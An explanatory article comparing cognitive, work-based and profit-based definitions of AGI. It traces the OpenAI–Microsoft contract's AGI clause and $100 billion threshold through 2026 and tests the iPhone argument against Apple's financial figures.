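# Defining AGI by human-level cognition or by economic value: the OpenAI–Microsoft profit threshold and the iPhone argument

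## What does AGI mean, and what can a definition of it measure?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people across a very wide range of tasks, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one thing well. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others have said they intend to build it. There is no agreed definition, so the same system can be AGI by one definition and fall far short by another. Some definitions are based on a system's cognitive abilities, some on what paid work it can do, and at least one, from a commercial contract, on how much money it could make.

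### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a paper about war, and its definition there already combined mental ability with work. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. It defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, still quotes this definition in its background note *AGI*. Gubrud seems to have cared most about usefulness. He added that the systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain, so long as they could replace human brains in tasks ranging from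 managing a mine to planning a battle.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts that he suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title. The book's description doesn't mention industry or armies, only systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied, complex problems and learn to solve new ones they had not met when they were built.

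The definitions have multiplied since. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine prominent ones. Legg and Goertzel popularised one of these, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues asked which tasks and which people, questions that are hard to answer for nearly every other definition too. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, complain that the criteria shift each time an AI system masters something that people had thought needed human intellect. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt the term names a coherent concept. The paper itself accepts the variety of meanings and identifies the bottleneck as turning any of them into something measurable. For its note, METR stipulates that AGI is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical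 work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

### Mental ability, paid work and money

A cognitive definition calls a system AGI when its mental abilities match a human standard, regardless of what it earns. Hendrycks and colleagues require an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth) across ten areas of cognition. One test item checks whether the AI can recall an address that a user mentioned earlier in the day. Most adults can do this, and the definition counts it even though nobody would pay much for it. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, got full marks for mathematics on these tests but zero for storing new long-term memories.

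Under a work-based definition, a system is AGI when it does most paid work better than people do. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Strong evidence of AGI in this sense would be a system that keeps accounts, drafts contracts and handles customer complaints better than the people now paid to do so. The system would not have to reason like a human to qualify.

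A money-based definition calls a system AGI when it makes, or could make, a stated sum. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer at the time. Willison (2026) quotes the key passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. It says AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The evidence would be company accounts or a convincing projection of them. Morris and colleagues discuss a similar test with a much smaller sum, proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which someone gives an AI system $100,000 and sees whether it can turn the money into $1 million within several months. In Suleyman's test the system itself has to earn the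 money, while a company can make $100 billion from a system through good salesmanship, a strong brand and a lack of competitors.

### Ability and use

Morris and colleagues propose six principles for any definition of AGI, one of which is that it should concern a system's potential and not its deployment. For example, if AGI means that AI has replaced a certain share of workers, no system can qualify until employers, regulators and the public have all accepted it. A good enough demonstration would suffice if AI only had to be capable of replacing those workers. Morris and colleagues would rather keep law, ethics and social acceptance out of a technical judgement, since any of these could stop a capable system from producing economic value.

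However, it is easy to overstate an ability from a test, and faults tend to show up in use. Burnell and colleagues favour cognitive tests but say clearly that these cannot replace trials of a system in the particular workflow where it will be used. Speed is one of their reasons for looking beyond cognitive scores. A system that takes six hours to book a flight can book flights, in a sense, but it is much less useful than one that takes a minute. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly do not offer their own score as a direct predictor of automation or of how far AI will spread through the economy.

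A high score on a cognitive test is evidence of a system's ability, but only weak evidence of how much it will be used. Low use is also weak evidence of poor ability, since firms may not use a capable system because of a ban, a high price or habit.

### Revenue, profit and benefit to society

Another complication with money-based definitions is that they could count several different sums. Revenue is what customers pay. Profit is revenue minus costs. The total benefit to society is what everyone gains, whether or not they pay, minus the costs of supply and any harm to other people.

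Revenue, profit and benefit to society can differ widely, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company charges $20 a month for an AI assistant that is worth $100 a month to the user and costs $25 a month to run. The company has $20 in revenue and loses $5. The user gains $80, and society as a whole gains $75, which is the $100 of worth less the $25 running cost. If the company raises the price to $60 and the user stays, its $5 loss becomes a $35 profit, the user's gain falls to $40, and the total gain is still $75. The assistant's abilities haven't changed, but value capture, the share of the value a technology creates that its maker keeps as profit, has risen to a little under half.

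OpenAI's finances show that a company can have revenue without making a profit. When the $100 billion figure came out, The Decoder noted that the company was running at a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive still listed buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue was "relatively small" among the things the company does that look weird (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). A threshold of $100 billion in profit is therefore much harder to meet than one of $100 billion in sales.

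METR's note mentions another economic definition, 10% growth in world GDP. This comes closer to measuring total benefit because it counts output no matter which company earns from it, but it largely misses what people get for free.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A condition is sufficient for AGI if everything that meets it is AGI. It is necessary if nothing can be AGI without meeting it. A complete definition has to supply both, and many proposed tests supply at most one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for instance, once listed five tasks for a would-be AGI, among them understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues reply that failure at some of these may well show that a system is not AGI, but that success at all of them might not show that it is. (The cooking is doubtful even as a necessary condition,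 because it demands a robot body, and most definitions do not.)

The $100 billion figure can likewise be read as a sufficient condition, meaning that any system able to make that much is AGI, or as a necessary one, meaning that no system is AGI until it can make that much. An enormously profitable product with no general intelligence would refute only the first claim, while a highly intelligent system that could never turn a profit would refute only the second.

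It is unclear whether the reported contract made the ability to generate the profit only necessary for AGI or also sufficient, and anyone attacking or defending the figure needs to choose a reading first. The passage in The Information says "only when", which strictly states a necessary condition. Willison skeptically restates it as AGI "whenever" OpenAI's systems can generate the profit, which makes the condition sufficient too. In The Decoder's account, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, so the profit alone would not have been enough.

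### One invented system

Suppose a university builds a system that reasons, remembers, reads and learns as well as an educated adult. In careful trials, it also outperforms experienced staff at most kinds of paid work. The university gives it away and covers the running costs from a grant. The legislature then bars it from hospitals, courts, banks, schools and most other workplaces, so people use it at home for homework, difficult letters and minor health questions.

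This system is AGI by a cognitive definition. Its price and legal status don't affect whether it can follow an argument or recall yesterday's conversation.

Under a work-based definition, whether the system is AGI depends on what "outperform" refers to. If it refers to what the system can do, the trials show that it is AGI. If it refers to work the system actually does in the economy, it is far from AGI, because it does hardly any. Without the trials, reasoning like an educated adult would not have been enough, since an educated adult cannot do most other people's jobs better than they can. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same distinction when they say they measure cognitive abilities and not specialised know-how with a market value.

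The system fails a money-based definition because it brings in no revenue and costs money to run, however much good it does in people's homes. A defender of the $100 billion test might argue that the reported term referred to an ability to generate profit, and that this system could generate plenty if the university charged for it and the ban were lifted. That may be true, but the result would then depend on assumptions about price, law and competition, which the test would have to specify before anyone could apply it. While free copies are available and the ban is in place, the system can't make those profits.

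If the legislature repealed the ban overnight, the system's code would stay the same, so its status would not change under a definition based on ability. Under a definition based on use, the system would start to become AGI as firms adopted it. Under one based on profit, it would still not be AGI while it remained free. People who find it absurd that a vote could turn a system into AGI are probably thinking of AGI as an ability, while those who find it reasonable because they worry about the effect on jobs are thinking about use.

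### Why the choice matters

The different meanings of "AGI" would cause less trouble if each had its own name, but contracts, company announcements and forecasts all use the same term. Under a clause in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, the arrival of AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which gave the definition legal force. Willison dates the clause's apparent end to 27 April 2026. OpenAI's mission still names AGI, but Altman's statement of principles, published on 26 April, does not define it.

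On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that no contract now depended on the term and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit whose test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments Astra had just nearly completed, declined to call the model AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra scored 99.9% using OpenAI-specific supporting software, but 62.7% on the foundation's neutral setup. On a separate test of workplace tasks across 44 occupations, Live Science reports, Astra ranked well below where its predecessor had ranked. These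 results don't contradict each other, because the puzzles bear on a cognitive definition of AGI and the workplace tasks on a work-based one. Brockman did not say which definition he had in mind.

Forecasts of AGI also depend on the definition. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may be predicting a set of test results, a change in who does the world's paid work, or a certain level of profit at one company, and these could happen years apart. Two forecasters might agree about how the technology will develop and still give different dates.

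## What did OpenAI and Microsoft agree about AGI and $100 billion?

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft contained the AGI clause, which made Microsoft's rights depend on whether AGI had arrived. The companies changed the clause in 2023 and 2025 before dropping it. The versions differed on who could decide that AGI had arrived and what Microsoft would then lose. The figure of about $100 billion comes from the 2023 version.

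### The 2019 licence

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another $1 billion. In return it got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI said publicly that it needed a lot of money for computing, and that building a product to raise the money would change its focus. Its solution, quoted by Willison, was to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies".

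The prefix mattered because anything that counted as AGI would fall outside the licence. For almost seven years the public did not know how the contract defined AGI, until the agreement became an exhibit in the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This original definition is almost word for word the Charter's, and it doesn't include a sum of money.

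OpenAI would declare that AGI had arrived. No outside body had to check the declaration, since OpenAI presented outside verification as new when it introduced it in 2025. Accounts differ on what Microsoft would then lose. Willison says its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become null and void. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary from early 2026, says exclusive rights to the technology would revert to OpenAI. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests something milder, in which Microsoft would keep the older models but get no licence to AGI. On any of these readings, Microsoft would miss out on the most valuable thing OpenAI might ever build. Reuters guesses that this was easy to concede in 2019, when AGI seemed remote.

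### How the profit cap worked

The $100 billion figure comes from OpenAI's unusual corporate structure. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a "capped-profit" company beneath itself, which could raise money from investors but limited their returns. The cap applies to the total an investor receives over time. In an invented example, an investor puts in $10 million under a cap of $200 million and takes a share whenever the company pays out profits. Once those shares add up to $200 million, the payments stop and the nonprofit gets the rest. The cap doesn't guarantee a return, so if the company never makes a profit, it owes the investor nothing.

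In a July 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, described the cap as "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was very constraining or very altruistic. She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure, its cloud business, where revenue could far exceed any capped return on the investment.

### The profit threshold of 2023

Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. The 2023 agreement reportedly added the term "sufficient AGI", meaning AGI able to generate a set level of profit. The Information got this profit level from documents that OpenAI distributed to investors. It equaled the most profit that the earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim.

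The figure was therefore a sum of investors' caps. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone based it on how much money a generally intelligent system ought to make. If OpenAI had given its early investors lower caps, the threshold would have been lower, and a less capable system could have met it.

It also means that the $100 billion is a cumulative total, although some reports treat it as annual profit. A company that pays these investors $10 billion a year would reach it in ten years. The reported wording could refer either to OpenAI's profits or to the investors' share of them. If the early investors took half of every payout, OpenAI would have to distribute $200 billion before they received $100 billion. Willison's paraphrase is about the profit OpenAI's systems generate, while The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes returns of around $100 billion or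 more for early investors.

Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out in the Musk trial, set a target of $92 billion for the return on its early investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is close to the $100 billion threshold. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by then, so it was hoping for roughly seven times its money. If its contractual cap was near that target, Microsoft alone would account for most of the $100 billion, and the threshold would have largely measured what OpenAI might owe Microsoft. But Bloomberg calls the $92 billion a goal and does not say that it was the cap, so the similarity between the two figures is only suggestive.

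No public copy of the 2023 term seems to exist. The contract made public at the trial was the 2019 one. OpenAI has since filed for a share offering. Such filings often describe important contracts, but CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that this one was confidential. The profit threshold is therefore known only from press reports, most of which repeat The Information.

### What "ability to generate" would have required

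The reported test was whether OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the profits. Read literally, OpenAI could have met it before making any profit. For example, in a year of heavy losses, it could have released a new model and forecast that the model would earn early investors $15 billion a year for seven years, or $105 billion in total. If that forecast was sound, the model had the ability to generate the profits.

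It would be very hard to settle whether the forecast is sound. The forecast depends on what customers will pay, what computing will cost and how soon a rival releases something better, and an honest forecaster could get $30 billion or $300 billion by changing a few assumptions. The passage that The Information published does not name anyone to judge between such forecasts. OpenAI would have had a reason to favour the high ones, and Microsoft could have lost rights worth billions because of one.

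Requiring booked profit would have avoided this argument, but OpenAI might then have had a system that everyone agreed was AGI and still have waited years to book the profit, while Microsoft held a licence to the system. The word "ability" looks like a compromise between avoiding the argument and avoiding the delay, though this is a guess, as no drafting history is available.

### Did the threshold replace the Charter's definition?

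Willison and The Decoder draw on the same report, but Willison's paraphrase treats the profit threshold as the whole definition of AGI, while The Decoder calls it "one key addition" to a definition based on work.

The Decoder's version seems more likely. The trial exhibit shows that the 2019 contract already had a work-based definition, so the 2023 negotiators had a definition to add to. The name "sufficient AGI" also suggests an addition, because it implies that some AGI systems are not yet sufficient. And when Reuters discussed the clause in 2026, it criticised the work-based wording as vague and did not mention the $100 billion. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the 2023 agreement could have redefined AGI from scratch and kept the word.

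If the profit threshold was added to a work-based definition, it made AGI harder to declare. A system that outperformed people at most work but could not make enough money would not have qualified. The iPhone would not have qualified either, because it is hugely profitable but cannot outperform people at most work. This arrangement would be much less strange than defining intelligence as $100 billion, which is how the agreement is popularly summarized.

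Sources differ on what Microsoft would have lost under the 2023 terms. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. However, Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that, under the terms in force until October 2025, Microsoft would have lost its privileged access as soon as AGI was officially recognized. The two accounts are compatible if Microsoft would have kept access but lost its exclusive position.

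### The expert panel of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure. Microsoft had held approval rights over OpenAI's major decisions since 2019, and a Microsoft executive testified that these covered the change. According to Fortune (2025), some critics objected that profits that should have served a charitable purpose might now go to OpenAI's investors, founders and employees. The companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, which left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion.

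If the end of the caps meant that early investors no longer had a maximum entitlement, a threshold equal to that maximum was undefined unless the contract stated the sum in dollars. In its announcement of the new terms, OpenAI (2025) did not mention a profit threshold or give any other definition of AGI.

It would still be up to OpenAI to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. If the panel agreed, the companies' revenue-share agreement would end. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The arrival of AGI would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights, including Azure's position as the only cloud for OpenAI's API, the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models.

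If AGI had been declared under the new terms, Microsoft would have kept much more than under the old ones. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models created after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and the code for running and adjusting models did not count as research, so Microsoft would have kept those too. It could have kept using an AGI system that OpenAI had built, but would have lost access to the methods for building the next one. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before any declaration, the agreement capped the computing power it could use, at levels far above what leading models needed at the time.

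The panel gave Microsoft some protection against a premature declaration, but how much is unclear. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply, and concludes that those with the most at stake were still making the decision. That may be too strong, because an independent panel could have rejected OpenAI's declaration. But outsiders can't tell how independent the panel would have been without knowing who appointed its members and what definition they had to apply.

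On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that they had not changed their contract's definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. They did not give the definition. They were comparing their terms with those they had described in October 2025, so the statement is not evidence that the 2023 profit threshold was still in place.

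### The end of the clause in April 2026

Two months later the companies rewrote the agreement again. The immediate cause, which had little to do with AGI, was that OpenAI wanted to offer products on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft worried this could breach the Azure contract, according to reporting by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

Microsoft (2026) announced the amendment on 27 April. OpenAI could now serve customers through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would continue paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, which had been 20%.

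The announcement does not contain the term AGI. Willison and The Verge both inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause had ended, and Exame reported that there was no longer a panel or any formal duty for OpenAI to announce AGI. After the amendment, nobody had to decide whether AGI had arrived, and Microsoft would lose nothing if it did, because it had already given up the exclusivity it would have lost. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI, and got a limit on their total.

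The limit is $38 billion, according to The Information, as cited in AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*. It would save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030, which implies that the uncapped payments would have totaled about $135 billion. Both estimates are very rough because they depend on forecasts of OpenAI's revenue, but they indicate how much money the panel's verdict could have affected.

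### Why define AGI by money?

Companies have good reasons to avoid a contract that depends on a philosophical question. Reuters compares the AGI clause to catastrophe bonds, which pass an insurer's risk of hurricanes and other disasters on to investors. Early bonds were unclear about what would trigger a payout, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bonds covered. Newer bonds tend to use triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of experimental drugs also sometimes use an observable trigger, promising the seller an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the treatment by a certain date.

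Profit has some of the same advantages. Accountants have rules for measuring it and auditors check the results, whereas no profession certifies that a machine outperforms people at most work. A judge would find it much easier to decide whether a company had reached a profit target than whether a machine was generally intelligent.

The comparison with catastrophe bonds supports a money trigger less than it first appears to. Reuters contrasts wind speed with total insurance-industry losses, which are themselves a sum of money, and wind speed is the better trigger because nobody can dispute or influence it. A company has a lot of influence over its profits, which it can raise by cutting research or lower by building data centres. And if the contract required only an "ability to generate" profit, most of the advantage of auditing disappears, because auditors can check past profits much more reliably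 than they can check an ability.

The drug example is closer to the 2025 expert panel, since a third party decides in both cases. But the Food and Drug Administration exists independently of any merger, while OpenAI and Microsoft had to create their panel and told the public nothing about its standards.

A better explanation for the choice of $100 billion is that it protected a promised return. Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI and could lose its rights if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. Because the threshold equalled the most that investors were entitled to receive, OpenAI could not make that declaration until it was able to pay them in full. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, handing its investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to working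 for humanity.

The profit threshold did not fully protect Microsoft. If Hood was right that most of Microsoft's money would come from Azure, Microsoft would have missed most of what it hoped to gain even if OpenAI had paid the full capped return. OpenAI's ability to pay $100 billion was also worth less to Microsoft than the money itself.

### What each side stood to gain

OpenAI's most direct gain from declaring AGI would have been an end to its payments to Microsoft. Reuters put these at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue and noted that they would essentially end once AGI arrived, which mattered because OpenAI was preparing to go public. OpenAI would also have been free of Microsoft's exclusive rights. The gain would have been smaller if ending the revenue-share agreement also stopped Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, but the October 2025 announcement is unclear on this point.

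Microsoft had the opposite interest, though its stake in OpenAI softened it a little. After October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company, so each dollar that OpenAI stopped paying it would have left it about 73 cents worse off, ignoring taxes. It therefore had good reason to want a demanding definition of AGI and a slow process.

Microsoft also had reason to fear a surprise declaration of AGI, and would naturally want some check on one. It had no seat on OpenAI's board. GeekWire reports that when the board fired Altman in November 2023, it did not consult Microsoft, which learned of the decision only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

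OpenAI also had reasons to avoid a dispute. Until October 2025 it needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and it relied on Microsoft for much of its computing power. If OpenAI had declared AGI and Microsoft had contested it, the dispute could have spent years in court and hurt any share offering. This may be why the two companies never openly fought over whether AGI had arrived, even as the money at stake grew.

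These incentives make it hard to take either company's statements about AGI at face value. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder. He suggested 10% growth of the world economy as the real test, which almost no system could pass soon. He may well have believed this, but it was also the most convenient view for Microsoft. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", and later that year he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and people had barely noticed. Nothing suggests he meant this as a declaration under the contract, and OpenAI was still paying the revenue share months afterwards.

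### Brockman's "AGI era"

By September 2026, OpenAI's executives could talk about AGI without consequences under the Microsoft agreement. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, 129 days after the amended deal, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Tech Trenches reports that he also told them there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

Reports differ on how strongly Brockman claimed that AGI had arrived. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. On whether Astra marked AGI's arrival, he said only, "I think it might be about this model." Siegler quotes a report in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and says it is "not unreasonable" to feel that its era has begun. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman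 says AGI has arrived* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that he told reporters Astra qualifies as AGI. His quoted words support Axios' more careful account better.

Earlier in the year, during the Musk trial, Brockman had said OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI. He explained that the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world", as quoted in Techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026). Astra may explain the change, since it was a much stronger model and could work directly inside other software. Brockman may also have chosen his words more carefully before a jury than at a product launch. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong interest in the outcome.

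Brockman's remark about contracts seems to have concerned only Microsoft. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that part of Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion fundraising in early 2026 could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If that condition still applies, achieving AGI would bring OpenAI new money from Amazon, whereas under the old clause it would have ended payments to Microsoft.

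## Does the iPhone show that economic value is not general intelligence?

Hendrycks and colleagues knew about the $100 billion figure when they published their cognitive definition of AGI in October 2025. In response, they distinguished AGI from economically valuable AI, arguing that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can be worth billions without having general intelligence. The argument takes up one sentence of a long paper and includes no figures from Apple. With those figures added, it is a good argument against treating profit as sufficient for AGI, but it gives no reason to reject the claim that AGI must, among other things, be able to make a profit.

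### Human-level, economically valuable and economy-level AI

Hendrycks and colleagues mention the iPhone while distinguishing three kinds of AI. Human-level AI has the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and their definition of AGI concerns only this kind. Economically valuable AI is the kind they associate with OpenAI and Microsoft's $100 billion profit threshold. They don't define it further, but presumably it includes any AI that makes or saves a lot of money, however few tasks it can do. Economy-level AI could take over the work of a whole economy. Their example is Replacement AI, which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

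A program that predicts when an airline's engine parts will fail could be worth billions and be useless for anything else, so it would be economically valuable without being human-level. A system with the mind of a good schoolteacher would be human-level, but it might not be able to perform surgery, design bridges or argue appeals, since few schoolteachers can. An economy-level system would have to do all those jobs, as well as manual work such as bricklaying. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are not testing for a "superhuman aggregate" of the combined knowledge and skills of educated people.

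The iPhone is economically valuable but falls short of human-level intelligence. It is irrelevant to economy-level AI, because no phone can do most of the economy's work. The iPhone argument therefore does not rule out work-based economic definitions of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter. Hendrycks and colleagues instead set economy-level AI aside because it involves physical tasks and more expertise than any one person has.

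### The argument step by step

Written out in full, and with the contract's figure in place of "billions", the argument goes like this:

1. If earning $100 billion were enough to make something AGI, everything that had earned $100 billion would be AGI.
2. The iPhone has earned $100 billion.
3. The iPhone is not AGI.
4. Therefore, earning $100 billion is not enough to make something AGI.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise only states what "enough" means, although a defender of the profit test could object that "everything" is too broad because the test was only meant for AI.

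The third premise seems obvious, but there are two ways to deny it. The first is to say that AGI is whatever the parties to a contract define it to be, just as a parking bylaw can define "vehicle" to include a horse. That works for a contract, but the public would then learn only about a company's finances from a declaration of AGI, and nothing about how well a machine can think.

The other way is to point out that new iPhones run AI assistants. An app on a phone can connect to a model like GPT-5, which scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' own scale. Most of that intelligence is in a data centre, but the simplest reply is to use an older iPhone as the example, such as the 2010 model, which nobody thinks was generally intelligent.

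The paper's support for the second premise has a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues say the iPhone generates "billions", but the threshold is $100 billion. Someone could accept that many narrow products earn $5 billion and still believe that only a general intelligence could earn twenty times as much. The argument therefore depends on how much the iPhone has made.

### What the iPhone has earned

Apple's 2026 financial year, which ended on 26 September, was its best ever, with revenue of $479 billion, according to Apple (2026). iPhone sales were $254.1 billion, or 53% of the total, according to the Italian technology site Melamorsicata's *478,8 miliardi* (2026), which cites Apple's annual report. At that rate, iPhone sales reach $100 billion in less than five months. Apple's profit after tax was $132.2 billion, so the company as a whole passed the reported threshold in a single year, although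 that threshold was a cumulative total.

Neither number is the iPhone's profit, which Apple doesn't publish. Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), the previous annual report, lists iPhone sales separately, but it gives gross margin (sales minus the direct cost of what was sold) only for all products together and for all services together. It gives research, marketing and administrative costs only for the whole company. Any figure for the iPhone's profit is therefore an estimate.

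A rough estimate of the iPhone's profit is possible. Apple's gross margin on products was 39.3% in fiscal 2026. If the iPhone was typical of those products, its gross profit was about $99.9 billion, which by coincidence is almost exactly the threshold. Apple also spent about $76 billion on research, marketing and administration. If the iPhone's share of these costs matched its share of sales, it was about $40 billion, which leaves roughly $60 billion in profit before tax. The same calculation for fiscal 2025 gives about $46 billion, so the iPhone seems to have made a little over $100 billion in two years.

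Both assumptions could be wrong, since the iPhone may have a better or worse margin than the Mac and may need more or less research. But over a slightly longer period, the errors would have to be very large to matter. iPhone sales totaled about $865 billion in the four financial years from 2023 to 2026. Apple would have made $100 billion from them at any margin above 12%, and its overall after-tax margin in 2026 was about 28%.

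Counterpoint Research's *iPhone a decade of billions* estimates that Apple sold 1.17 billion iPhones in the phone's first ten years, earning $775 billion in revenue and $250 billion in profit. Even if the true profit were half that, the iPhone would still have passed the threshold. The worry about AI assistants doesn't apply to these figures, because the iPhone earned this money before any phone could run something like ChatGPT.

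Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of "economic value", which is broader than Apple's profit. Asymco's *The first trillion dollars is always the hardest* (January 2017) estimated that services such as Instagram, Airbnb and ride-sharing apps had taken in more than $500 billion through iOS, the iPhone's operating system, outside Apple's App Store. The estimate overstates the iPhone's contribution, because it counts those companies' revenue rather than their profit and because many customers would have booked the same room or ride on another phone or a laptop. Even so, Apple's accounts leave out a lot of the value that the iPhone has helped create. "Billions" was a big understatement, and the second premise also holds at $100 billion.

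### Did the phone earn the money, or did Apple?

A defender of the profit test might say that the iPhone fails it because the phone itself has no ability to generate profits. The reported contract term referred to the "ability to generate" profits, and an iPhone in a warehouse generates none. Apple makes the money, with the help of its brand, suppliers, shops and about 167,000 employees.

But an OpenAI model also earns nothing until a company rents computers to run it, sets a price and finds customers. If what OpenAI earns by selling its models counts as money the models generate, then what Apple earns by selling iPhones should count in the same way. The alternative is to require a system to make the money by itself, as Suleyman's $1 million test does, but there is no sign that the OpenAI–Microsoft contract required this.

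Apple's accounts also show how much profit can change without any change in what an iPhone can do. Apple says tariff refunds raised its gross margin by about one percentage point in the last quarter of fiscal 2026. On sales of $114.5 billion, that is about $1.1 billion. Evans (2026), in *Apple Q4 financials*, adds that the underlying margin fell from the previous quarter because memory had become more expensive.

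Apple's profits also depend on competition and law. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice sued Apple, alleging that it had monopolised or tried to monopolise the smartphone market. In April 2025 a federal court in California barred the company from charging commission on purchases made outside an app. Apple says it has substantial defences to the first case and has appealed against the ruling in the second. If it loses both, its profits could fall by billions of dollars a year without any change to the phones.

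### Advertising systems as a closer case

The iPhone is an awkward example because it isn't an AI system. If the profit test applies only to AI, the first premise should read "every AI that had earned $100 billion would be AGI", and a phone can't refute that. A better counterexample would be a very profitable AI system that does one thing, and the best candidate is probably the software that chooses advertisements for Google and Meta.

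When someone opens Instagram, this software has a fraction of a second to choose among a large number of advertisements. In a simple version, it estimates the chance that this person will click on each advertisement, multiplies the chance by what the advertiser has offered to pay for a click, and shows the one with the highest result. Suppose a shoe shop offers $2 a click and a bank offers 50 cents. If the person has a 1% chance of clicking on the shoes and a 6% chance of clicking on the bank, the shoes are worth 2 cents on average and the bank 3 cents. The software shows the bank. (The real systems take more into account, such as whether an advertisement will annoy people.)

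The estimates come from machine learning on enormous records of past clicks. No human could make them as quickly or as well, so the software is clearly AI and is superhuman at its one task. It is also extremely narrow, since it can't hold a conversation, plan a trip or learn a new job.

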